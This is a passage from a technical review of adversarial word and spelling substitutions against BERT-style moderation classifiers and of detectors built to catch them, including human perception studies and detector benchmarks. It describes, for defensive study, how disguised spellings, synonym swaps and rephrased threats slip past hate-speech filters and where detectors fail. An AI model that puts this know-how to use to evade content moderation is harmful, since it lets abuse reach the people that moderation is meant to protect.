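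The raters also scored how natural each text sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among successful texts that kept their sentiment, the score fell by 0.50 for people and 0.67 for TextFooler. None of the differences in naturalness between people and programs was statistically significant, but only about 48 human texts qualified, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

People needed far fewer queries than the programs, but their count of 10.9 excludes the queries used to colour the words, one for each word. They were also slow, taking an average of 28 minutes per review. Someone posting on a website would not have the colours or the confidence scores.

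In one review, a worker changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the simplest movies", while TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest". "Simplest" is an ordinary word, so FGWS might well leave it unchanged. Mozes and colleagues compared the texts on sentiment, naturalness and grammar. They did not test how easily a detector catches them, but they published the texts, so other researchers could do so.

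### What readers notice

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to read film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks had substituted words in some of the reviews to fool DistilBERT classifiers. Each person saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order and marked each as written by a human or altered by a computer. They marked 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones as altered. On a balanced set, a detector with these rates would be 69% accurate.

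Readers were much more suspicious of texts they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest, barely above the rate for unaltered texts. A moderator would therefore notice clumsy substitutions but miss most smooth ones.

The paper also reports that readers found more grammar errors in altered texts they believed to be human than in those they suspected. This may be a mistake, because the questionnaire asked whether a text followed the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the researchers read "yes" as "has errors", the true result is the opposite, and readers suspected 73.0% of the texts that seemed ungrammatical and 44.6% of those that seemed correct. That would also explain why one attack had the most reported errors when readers saw its texts alone but the fewest when they compared them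 with the originals.

Even when readers suspected a text had been altered, they identified only 45% of the changed words. In a separate task where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%.

These rates may be too high for lightly altered posts. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words replaced, and readers were more suspicious of texts with more replacements. TextFooler needed to replace only about 6% of the words in long film reviews.

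Tonni, Faustini and Dras reported a much smaller difference in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025). They produced four altered versions of each of 603 short film reviews and had crowdworkers rate the texts from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The average rating was 2.42 for altered texts and 2.05 for originals. Readers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. They gave a 4 or 5 to 21% of the texts altered by TextFooler, and the average rating of those texts did not differ significantly from that of the originals.

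Tonni and colleagues suggest that the two studies agree better if every score above 1 counts as suspicion. The share of altered texts that readers suspected then rises to 71%, but the share of originals rises to 61%, about three times the rate in the earlier study. The earlier study's heavier alterations and yes-or-no question are more likely explanations for the gap.

Readers also often disagreed with each other. Three people rated each of 315 texts, and all three gave the same score to only 43. Readers suspected BAE's texts less often than TextFooler's in the 2023 study but more often in the 2025 study.

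### What to ask a moderator

A site could ask a moderator whether someone has altered a flagged post, or whether the post breaks the rules. The reading studies suggest that people would be poor at detecting alterations.

In the earlier example of a million posts, FGWS raised 764 correct flags and 92,907 false ones. If moderators suspected posts at the rates that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, they would confirm about 461 of the correct flags and 19,900 of the false ones. Only 2.3% of the confirmed flags would be correct, and the moderators would dismiss 303 adversarial posts. The result could be worse in practice, because slang and unusual names might trigger FGWS and also make moderators suspicious.

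The flag itself might also influence the answer. Tonni and colleagues ran a smaller survey in which they told readers, truthfully, that most of the texts were altered. Readers gave a score of 4 or 5 to 31% of the altered texts, compared with 27% in the main survey, and to 26% of the originals, compared with 17%. The information seems to have made readers more suspicious without helping them tell the texts apart. The smaller survey had only 151 ratings of originals, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

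People are better at judging what a text means. The readers in the 2023 study gave altered texts their original sentiment label 71.9% of the time, compared with 88.8% for unaltered texts. The rate was 85.9% for TextFooler but 55.4% for BAE, not much better than guessing between two labels. In the study with human attackers, however, 82% of BAE's successful texts kept their original sentiment, perhaps because those reviews were longer and one changed word mattered less.

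This also makes the detection rates in earlier sections harder to interpret. Detector tests usually do not check whether a reader would still give an adversarial text its original label. If BAE changes "good" to "bad", the classifier's new label is correct. A detector that did not flag that text would still be marked down, even though no disguised message got through.

On a website, the same reasoning favours asking whether the post breaks the rules. The moderator can approve the post if a substitution has removed the insult for every reader, and can remove the post if the insult is still clear, without having to detect the substitution in either case.

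### How people disguise words online

The disguised words collected from real text are mostly altered spellings. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues gathered more than 600,000 of these spellings from 18 million sentences in nine datasets, which included hate speech and sensitive search queries. They built the collection for ANTHRO, an attack that reuses spellings people have written. People had repeated letters ("dirrrty"), inserted hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and used capitals to add a second meaning ("democRATs").

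ANTHRO finds these spellings by sound. It gives each word a code based mostly on its consonants, treating look-alike characters such as "0" and "o" as the same, and groups words that share a code. For a given word, it then keeps the group members within a set number of single-character edits, such as "dirrrty" for "dirty", which is two edits away.

ANTHRO matches words by sound, so it cannot find synonyms such as "heinous" for "horrible". It therefore shows that people alter spellings, but not how often they use a different word instead. It also collects accidental typos and unrelated words. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) point out in *NoisyHate* that ANTHRO treats "maim" and "mam" as versions of each other.

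Misspellings made by programs often look different from those made by people. Le and colleagues generated every variant that three attacks could produce from more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. Only 7.1% of the variants from TextBugger, which imitates human typos, and 0.27% of those from DeepWordBug appeared in the comments.

NoisyHate inserts altered spellings written by people into real comments from news sites, so the combinations are artificial. Ye and colleagues first removed comments containing non-standard English words, which would have excluded most comments whose writers had disguised a word themselves. They then used a BERT classifier to find the most important word in each remaining comment and replaced it with a spelling from ANTHRO. Crowdworkers checked the results, and 1,339 sentences remained.

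Detectors designed for synonyms may not work on such texts. FGWS would probably find no replacement for a spelling like "stuppppid", so that word could not trigger a flag. WDR could mask the word, but masking it would change little if the classifier had failed to recognise the insult. WDR did work against misspellings in film reviews and news items, but the rest of the text there usually supports the right label, unlike in a post whose only insult is misspelled.

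An unusual spelling is also weak evidence of the writer's intention. Someone who types "stuppppid" may be trying to evade a filter or just adding emphasis. A detector that flagged every such spelling would send many ordinary posts to moderators.

### Repairing the text instead of flagging it

A site can also try to undo the alterations before classifying the post. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues developed such a method at Facebook and New York University. They wanted to recognise engagement bait (posts that ask for likes, comments or shares) and listed ten types of alteration from public Facebook posts and earlier research.

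Two sets of rules clean the text. One removes characters inserted between letters, so "l.i.k.e" becomes "like". The other replaces look-alike symbols with ordinary letters, so "SH/\RE" becomes "SHARE". For the remaining alterations, the researchers designed word vectors called CW2V, which depend on spelling as well as context. CW2V compares each word with about 385 reference words, using the formula

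similarity = length of the shorter word / number of single-character edits between the words.

The similarity is 4/1 = 4 for "like" and "likee", and 4/4 = 1 for "like" and "share". Identical words get a similarity of twice their length, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. A small neural network turns the list of similarities into a vector, so a misspelled word gets a vector close to that of the correct word.

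Bhalerao and colleagues compared CW2V with BERT and with FastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words. These are the AUC scores for recognising engagement bait:

| Method | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| CW2V with rules | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| BERT alone | 71.3% | 61.2% |
| BERT with rules | 71.4% | 64.9% |
| FastText alone | 79.0% | 63.5% |
| FastText with rules | 79.2% | 75.1% |

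The paper's abstract reports a much smaller loss for CW2V than for FastText, but only CW2V used the rules in that comparison. With the same rules, FastText lost 4.1 points instead of 15.5 and remained more accurate than CW2V on both kinds of post. The rules therefore matter more than the new word vectors. The test was also artificial, because the researchers altered every word of more than two letters, while a person might disguise only the one or two words that matter.

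Repairing a text takes no moderator time and, if done correctly, does no harm to someone who repeated a letter for emphasis. But a wrong repair could mislead the classifier without anyone noticing. In tests by Ye and colleagues, four spelling correctors restored 58% to 76% of the altered words. They handled odd capitals well but often failed on repeated letters.

An attacker can also look for spellings that the repair doesn't correct. When Le and colleagues put two character clean-up steps and a spelling corrector in front of the classifiers, ANTHRO still changed the label in 73.7% of its attempts on average. Like a spell checker, this kind of repair does nothing against correctly spelled substitutes.

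### Naming the attack

Besides flagging an altered text, a program could try to name the attack that produced it. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) published 1.5 million successful attacks in *TCAB* for developing such programs. They ran twelve attack methods, some that change words and some that change letters, against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers. Three of the six datasets are for sentiment and three for abusive comments.

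TCAB resembles content moderation more closely than most detector tests do. In the abuse datasets, the researchers attacked only toxic comments that the classifier had recognised, so every successful attack made the classifier label a toxic comment harmless, which is the error that matters for a hate speech filter.

Five crowdworkers rated each of 5,581 altered texts. About 81% of the abusive comments still read as toxic, but only 48% to 52% of the sentiment texts kept their original label. Some of the loss may come from readers who would have disagreed with the label even before the text was altered. Even so, the difference suggests that results on sentiment texts are a poor guide to how well an attack preserves abuse.

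To recognise attacks, Asthana and colleagues combined a fine-tuned BERT model with three kinds of measurement: surface features such as punctuation, the probability of each token according to a language model, and the attacked classifier's outputs and internal values. The best version used a series of decision trees. On average, the method was 91.7% accurate at telling altered from clean texts and 66.7% accurate at naming the attack. Guessing among the eleven attacks and "clean" would be right 8.3% of the time. (The twelve attacks include two versions of TextBugger, which count as one here.)

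Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, tested the decision trees on classifiers and attacks left out of training. With an unseen classifier, the trees detected attacks with 87% accuracy and identified which attack was used with 57% accuracy. With an unseen attack, detection accuracy averaged 86%, but individual results ranged from 66% to 98%.

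Moderators can use the name of an attack to compare accounts, but not to determine whether a post is harmful. Xie and colleagues suggest that many accounts using the same attack may belong to one coordinated campaign, and that an unfamiliar attack may come from someone with more skill or resources.

Several posts from one account would also make the attack easier to identify. If each guess had a two-thirds chance of being right and the errors were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least three of five guesses were right. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since the program tends to confuse particular attacks with each other.

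Xie and colleagues have tested the method only on attacks they generated themselves, and they say the true test is whether it works against real attackers. They also warn that the same tools could expose dissidents who alter their posts to avoid surveillance.

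## What the detectors share and where they differ

FGWS, WDR, RDE, UAPAD, GPS and RTD-Guard look for different signs of an attack, but they all take at least part of their evidence from the classifier they protect. They differ in how much access they need and how often they have to run the classifier:

| Detector | What it measures | What it needs | Trains on attacked texts? | Extra queries per text |
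|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Fall in confidence after common words replace rare ones | Probabilities, word counts from the training data | No | 1 |
| WDR | Change in logits when it masks each word | Logits or probabilities | Yes | 1 per word |
| RDE | How unusual the text's vector is for its label | Internal vectors, training texts | No | 0 |
| UAPAD | Whether a fixed disturbance flips the label | Embeddings, gradients | No | 1 |
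| GPS | How far the vector moves when it masks each of 20 important words | Internal vectors, gradients | Yes | 20, plus one gradient computation |
| RTD-Guard | Change in confidence after it masks five odd-looking tokens | Probabilities | No | 1, plus one run of ELECTRA |

RDE needs the least computation per text, and RTD-Guard is the easiest to use with a rented classifier. FGWS has similar requirements, but the provider may not share the word counts it needs. UAPAD needs gradients only once, to compute its disturbance, but must add that disturbance to the embeddings of every text it checks.

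A site may still need attacked texts to set up a detector marked "no" in the fourth column. Mozes and colleagues used them to set one of FGWS's thresholds, and Rusert used them to choose UAPAD's weight.

### Voting on altered copies

Two other detectors run the classifier on many altered copies of a text and compare the labels. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, make 25 copies of each text. In each copy, they replace 60% of the words in a news item, or 80% in a film review, with random synonyms, but leave very common words unchanged. They then add up the logits from all the copies and flag the text if the label with the highest total differs from the label of the text as received. Because they add logits instead of counting labels, copies with clear results have more influence than doubtful ones.

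The copies can be badly worded. In one example, TextFooler altered a news item about a security flaw in web browsers, changing its label from "science and technology" to "world". One copy had "blue users at risk" where the item had "puts users at risk", but the vote still restored the label "science and technology", with 93.6% confidence.

With BERT classifiers, the detector's F1 over five attacks averaged 92.1% on AG News and 96.5% on IMDb, about five points higher than FGWS on both datasets. All five attacks, much like the detector, choose substitutes from lists of related words, so a random swap may sometimes restore the original word. The detector's F1 might be lower against BAE.

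A site could also use the label chosen by the vote without waiting for a moderator. When Wang and colleagues used the voted label for flagged texts, the BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDb reviews attacked by TextFooler rose from 9.5% to 89.1%. Chai and colleagues use a similar method, averaging the classifier's results over several rewrites, but they do not flag any texts.

VoteTRANS (2023) also replaces words with synonyms, but it compares only the labels, so it could work with a classifier that returns no probabilities. According to Zhu and colleagues, the number of queries grows with the number of words times the number of replacements per word. Ten replacements for every word of a 44-word news item would take 440 queries. They left VoteTRANS out of their accuracy comparison because it would have taken too long to run.

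### Depending on the classifier

A detector that reuses what the classifier has learned does not need its own examples of hate speech. A site can add it without changing the classifier, and fitting it can be quick. Yoo and colleagues fitted RDE in about 25 seconds.

The disadvantage is that a detector can flag a clean text just because the classifier has low confidence in its prediction. The clearest example is a baseline from *ADDMU* that flags every text whose confidence is below a threshold. If a site sets the threshold to flag 10% of clean texts, the baseline flags the 10% on which the classifier is least confident. Even so, it caught more adversarial texts than RDE in nine of 16 comparisons, all with ordinary attacks on BERT classifiers.

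For the six detectors in the table, the link between difficult texts and false alarms is mostly an inference. It follows from how UAPAD works, since a small disturbance can flip an uncertain label. It also fits Rusert's finding that WDR did better on film reviews when the classifier was more accurate. But FGWS wrongly flagged a review that the classifier had labelled with 99.4% confidence, so uncertainty does not explain every false alarm. A direct test would group clean texts by the classifier's confidence and compare false alarm rates.

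There are measurements of what happens when the classifier changes. Tuck and Verma set up GPS and two rival detectors for one classifier and then used them with another. The table gives F1 on the original classifier and then on the new one:

| Detector | From RoBERTa to DeBERTa | From DeBERTa to RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 88.6% → 82.7% | 85.2% → 88.0% |
| TextShield | 83.5% → 82.2% | 81.3% → 79.8% |
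| Sharp | 83.5% → 75.8% | 84.1% → 77.4% |

Sharp uses a fixed threshold, and its F1 fell by about seven points in both directions. GPS improved when it moved from DeBERTa to RoBERTa, which Tuck and Verma attribute to DeBERTa's larger capacity. A version trained on RoBERTa did only slightly better there (88.6%), so attacks on RoBERTa may also be easier for GPS to detect.

These results suggest that a site with a new classifier could keep its old detector for a while but should check the threshold. The two classifiers are similar in design, though, and a bigger change might reduce accuracy more. Judging from the detectors' designs, a full update would require new Gaussians for RDE and a new disturbance for UAPAD. Retraining WDR or GPS would require attacking the new classifier, which can take many hours.

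### Are adversarial texts fragile?

Most of these detectors assume that a small change can undo an adversarial attack, while a clean text should keep its label after random changes. Wang and colleagues tested this on AG News with an older, simpler neural network. They replaced a random 40% of the words in each text with a marker for unknown words. The classifier still labelled more than 90% of the clean texts correctly, and it returned to the right label for about half of the texts that TextFooler had altered.

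These texts were clearly fragile, but perhaps only because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues let attacks continue until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. They chose this limit so that adversarial texts would have about the same average confidence as clean ones. These are the detection rates for ordinary TextFooler attacks and for the extended version, with BERT classifiers and a false alarm rate of 10%:

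| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% → 31.2% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 73.9% → 66.0% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% → 41.9% | 76.1% → 83.3% | 45.7% → 49.9% |
| FGWS | 62.9% → 61.8% | 83.0% → 84.8% | 67.1% → 72.2% |
| RDE | 62.9% → 31.9% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 72.0% → 31.5% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% → 62.0% | 99.2% → 97.5% | 78.7% → 72.8% |

RDE lost about half of its detections on SST-2 and more than half on Yelp. FGWS and perplexity did about as well as before or better. The same was true against the more persistent attacks that Yoo and colleagues tried. The effect depends on the attack, since RDE caught about two thirds of the BAE texts on Yelp in both versions.

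RDE separated adversarial from unaltered text better than chance on the extended attacks, with an AUC between 73% and 85%. Yin and colleagues describe it as worse than random guessing because its F1, which was between 31% and 48% in the four tests behind this claim, fell below the 50% that a program would get by flagging half of a balanced set at random. The claim is true only against that baseline, since random guessing with a false alarm rate of 10% would get an F1 of only 17%.

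### ADDMU: two measures of uncertainty

Yin and colleagues reasoned that a classifier can be unstable on a text even when its confidence is high. Their detector, ADDMU, looks for this instability in two ways.

It first runs the classifier ten times on the same text, each time setting a random 20% of the values inside the network to zero. This technique, called dropout, is common in training but usually switched off afterwards. If p_ij is the probability of label i in run j and p̄_i is the average over the runs, the model uncertainty is

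MU = (1/C) Σ_i (1/10) Σ_j (p_ij − p̄_i)²,

where C is the number of labels. MU is zero if every run gives the same probabilities.

ADDMU then makes 100 copies of the text and masks between 10% and 40% of the tokens in each at random. If y is the label of the unmasked text and x_j is one of the copies, the data uncertainty is

DU = (1/100) Σ_j (1 − p_y(x_j)).

If the copies give the original label an average probability of 70%, DU is 0.3.

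To combine the two scores, ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of clean texts with a score at least as high. It then multiplies the p-values and flags the text if the product is low enough. For example, if 5% of clean texts have an equal or higher MU and 10% have an equal or higher DU, the product is 0.005. If the two scores were independent, about 3% of clean texts would have a product that low.

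ADDMU's small losses in the table suggest that low confidence only partly explains why adversarial texts are fragile. The classifier can be more than 90% confident in a wrong label and still change its answer more readily than it would for a clean text. But these attacks aimed only for high confidence, and an attacker might also look for rewordings that keep the same label under masking.

The tests did not include WDR, UAPAD, GPS or RTD-Guard. UAPAD seems particularly vulnerable, because 90% confidence in one of two labels requires a gap of at least 2.2 between the logits, and the gap for the reworded insult was 0.4.

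ADDMU needs 110 extra queries per text, about half as many as WDR needs for an average IMDb review. It also needs control over dropout, which a company that rents out a classifier might not offer. Yin and colleagues chose its settings using attacked validation texts.

Even ADDMU caught only 45.9% of the ordinary BAE texts on SST-2. This may be partly because BAE sometimes changed the meaning, as in a review where "a bright sheen" became "a bad sheen". The classifier's new label is then right, so there is no reason to expect the text to be fragile. Human judges decided that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the texts ADDMU missed but only 13.6% of those it caught. Without the texts whose sentiment had changed, the detection rate would be about 65%.

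### If a detector were robust, a classifier could be too

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detection is not much easier than classification, even though a detector doesn't have to find the right label.

He treats the classifier and the detector as one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an input x, up to a distance ε, if it gives x the right label and either rejects every altered version within distance ε or gives it the same right label. From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2. The new classifier handles an input x̂, which may be an altered version of x, as follows:

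1. It runs the system on x̂. If the system gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that input.

To see why this works, suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The search must find an input, because x itself is within range and the system accepts it. If the search finds a different input, x′, then x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. Since the system is robust up to ε and accepted x′, it must have given x′ the right label.

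The proof also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε, though again the detector may be very slow. The practical advantage of a detector is therefore that it may take less computation to build and run.

Tramèr used the result to check the published claims for 14 detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. One detector's claim implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Detectors tested only against attackers who don't know about them tend to look stronger than they are.

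### Distance in replaced words

Tramèr's examples are images, but the proof relies only on the triangle inequality, which also holds if the distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions where their words differ. If x̂ differs from x in three words, and x′ differs from x̂ in three words, then x′ differs from x in at most six. So in principle, a system that is robust to any six replacements yields a classifier that is robust to any three.

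That classifier could be extremely slow. A 20-word post with 50 possible replacements for each word has about 143 million versions with at most three words replaced. The search could stop at the first version the system accepts, but finding one might take a very long time.

A bigger problem is that no useful system can be robust to arbitrary replacements. "You are a lovely person" differs from "You are a horrible person" in only one word. A system robust to any one-word replacement would have to reject the harmless compliment or label it hateful.

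Attackers want only replacements that keep the meaning, but a rule allowing only synonyms can break the proof. "Smart" can become "impertinent", which can then become "rude", but "rude" is not a synonym of "smart". If the search reaches a text with "rude" in it, a detector robust only to direct synonyms has no guarantee for that text. A threshold on similarity of meaning has the same problem, since two small changes can add up to a large one.

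The proof carries over if every word belongs to exactly one group of synonyms and attackers can only swap words within a group. It also holds if the detector is robust to synonyms of synonyms. With ordinary synonym lists, Tramèr's result does not apply exactly, but it is still a reason for caution about strong claims.

On AG News, the classifier mislabelled 7.5% of unmodified items, and RTD-Guard missed 2.5% of the TextFooler texts with a false alarm rate of 10%. By the method Tramèr used for images, these errors add up to at most 20%, so the classifier and detector together would handle at least 80% of items correctly. If that held for every possible rewording and not just those TextFooler finds, a slow classifier would exist with at least 80% accuracy against attacks that replace half as many words.

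In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the best retrained classifier reached 51.5% under TextFooler and a classifier that used voting reached 78.6%, though under different conditions. The comparison does not make RTD-Guard's results implausible, because Zhu and colleagues measured how well it detects particular attacks, and success at that is a much weaker claim than robustness to every rewording.

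### How researchers build their tests

Most tests of these detectors use balanced sets and leave out attacks that failed to change the label. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that neither choice is realistic, and they describe two ways to build a test set.

One way to build a test set is to split the texts into two groups, attack one and leave the other clean. Researchers can then choose the share of adversarial texts, but the adversarial group keeps only the texts on which the attack succeeded. These were probably more often close to the decision boundary already, so a detector may get some of its score for recognising texts that were easy to attack.

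The other way is to attack every text and keep all the originals as the clean set. The proportion of adversarial texts then depends on the classifier and the attack. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and the attack succeeds on half of those, the set has 450 adversarial texts and 1,000 clean ones. Because the proportion depends mostly on the attack's success rate, F1 scores for a weak attack and a strong one are hard to compare.

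Detection rates can depend more on the dataset than on the detector. Yin and colleagues also tested detectors on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. RDE caught 46.3% of the TextFooler texts on SNLI and 96.0% on AG News. ADDMU caught 68.9% on SNLI and 99.2% on AG News. A site whose classifier does something other than sort news or reviews could therefore get much worse results than the usual tests suggest.

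Results for the same detector, dataset and attack can differ widely between papers. At a 10% false alarm rate, RDE caught 97.9% of the adversarial texts that TextFooler produced against BERT classifiers for Yelp reviews in tests by Yoo and colleagues, 95.8% in tests by Zhu and colleagues, and only 72.0% in tests by Yin and colleagues. The three papers' results on AG News are close, so a general fault in one version of RDE is unlikely. The Yelp classifiers or the selection of texts may have differed.

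The attacks can also differ from their published versions. The original BERT-Attack can consider up to 48 replacements for each piece of a word, which gives more than five million combinations for a word of four pieces. Tuck and Verma found this too slow and used a simpler version that replaces whole words. GPS's weakest results were against BERT-Attack, and they might have been different with the original version.

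Yoo and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both describe the true positive rate using the definition of precision. Their F1 scores fit the usual definition, so only the description seems to be wrong. It could still mislead a reader who wants to know how many flags would be correct.

### Larger classifiers and other languages

The papers that introduced the six detectors tested them on English texts and on classifiers that are small by current standards. Even the 2026 papers, on RTD-Guard and GPS, used BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers, which have at most a few hundred million parameters, while large language models often have many billions.

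Research on attacks has already included larger models. Tuck and Verma cite an attack called Charmer, which changes individual characters and often succeeds against large language models as well as BERT. An overview by Chai and colleagues lists an attack that uses a language model to rephrase text and fool misinformation classifiers, one of them built on another language model, Google's Gemma. They also reproduce an example of hate speech in which "I want to kill you" is rephrased as "I would love to send you to heaven today". A detector that looks for individual replaced words might not flag that sentence.

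A site that uses a large language model as its classifier through a paid service will usually lack the internal values that RDE, UAPAD and GPS need and the word counts that FGWS needs.

WDR and RTD-Guard could still work if the service returned probabilities. The models behind such services often have no mask token, but the detectors could delete words instead, which made little difference to RTD-Guard in tests with BERT. WDR would need a paid query for every word. VoteTRANS could work from labels alone, but it would need even more queries.

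The accuracy of these detectors is harder to predict. A larger model's predictions might be more stable on clean texts, which would reduce false alarms, but a successful attack on it might also be harder to undo. In another language, RTD-Guard would need a suitable discriminator and FGWS a good synonym list. WDR and RDE use neither, so they might be easier to transfer, but a site would still have to measure their error rates on its own texts.
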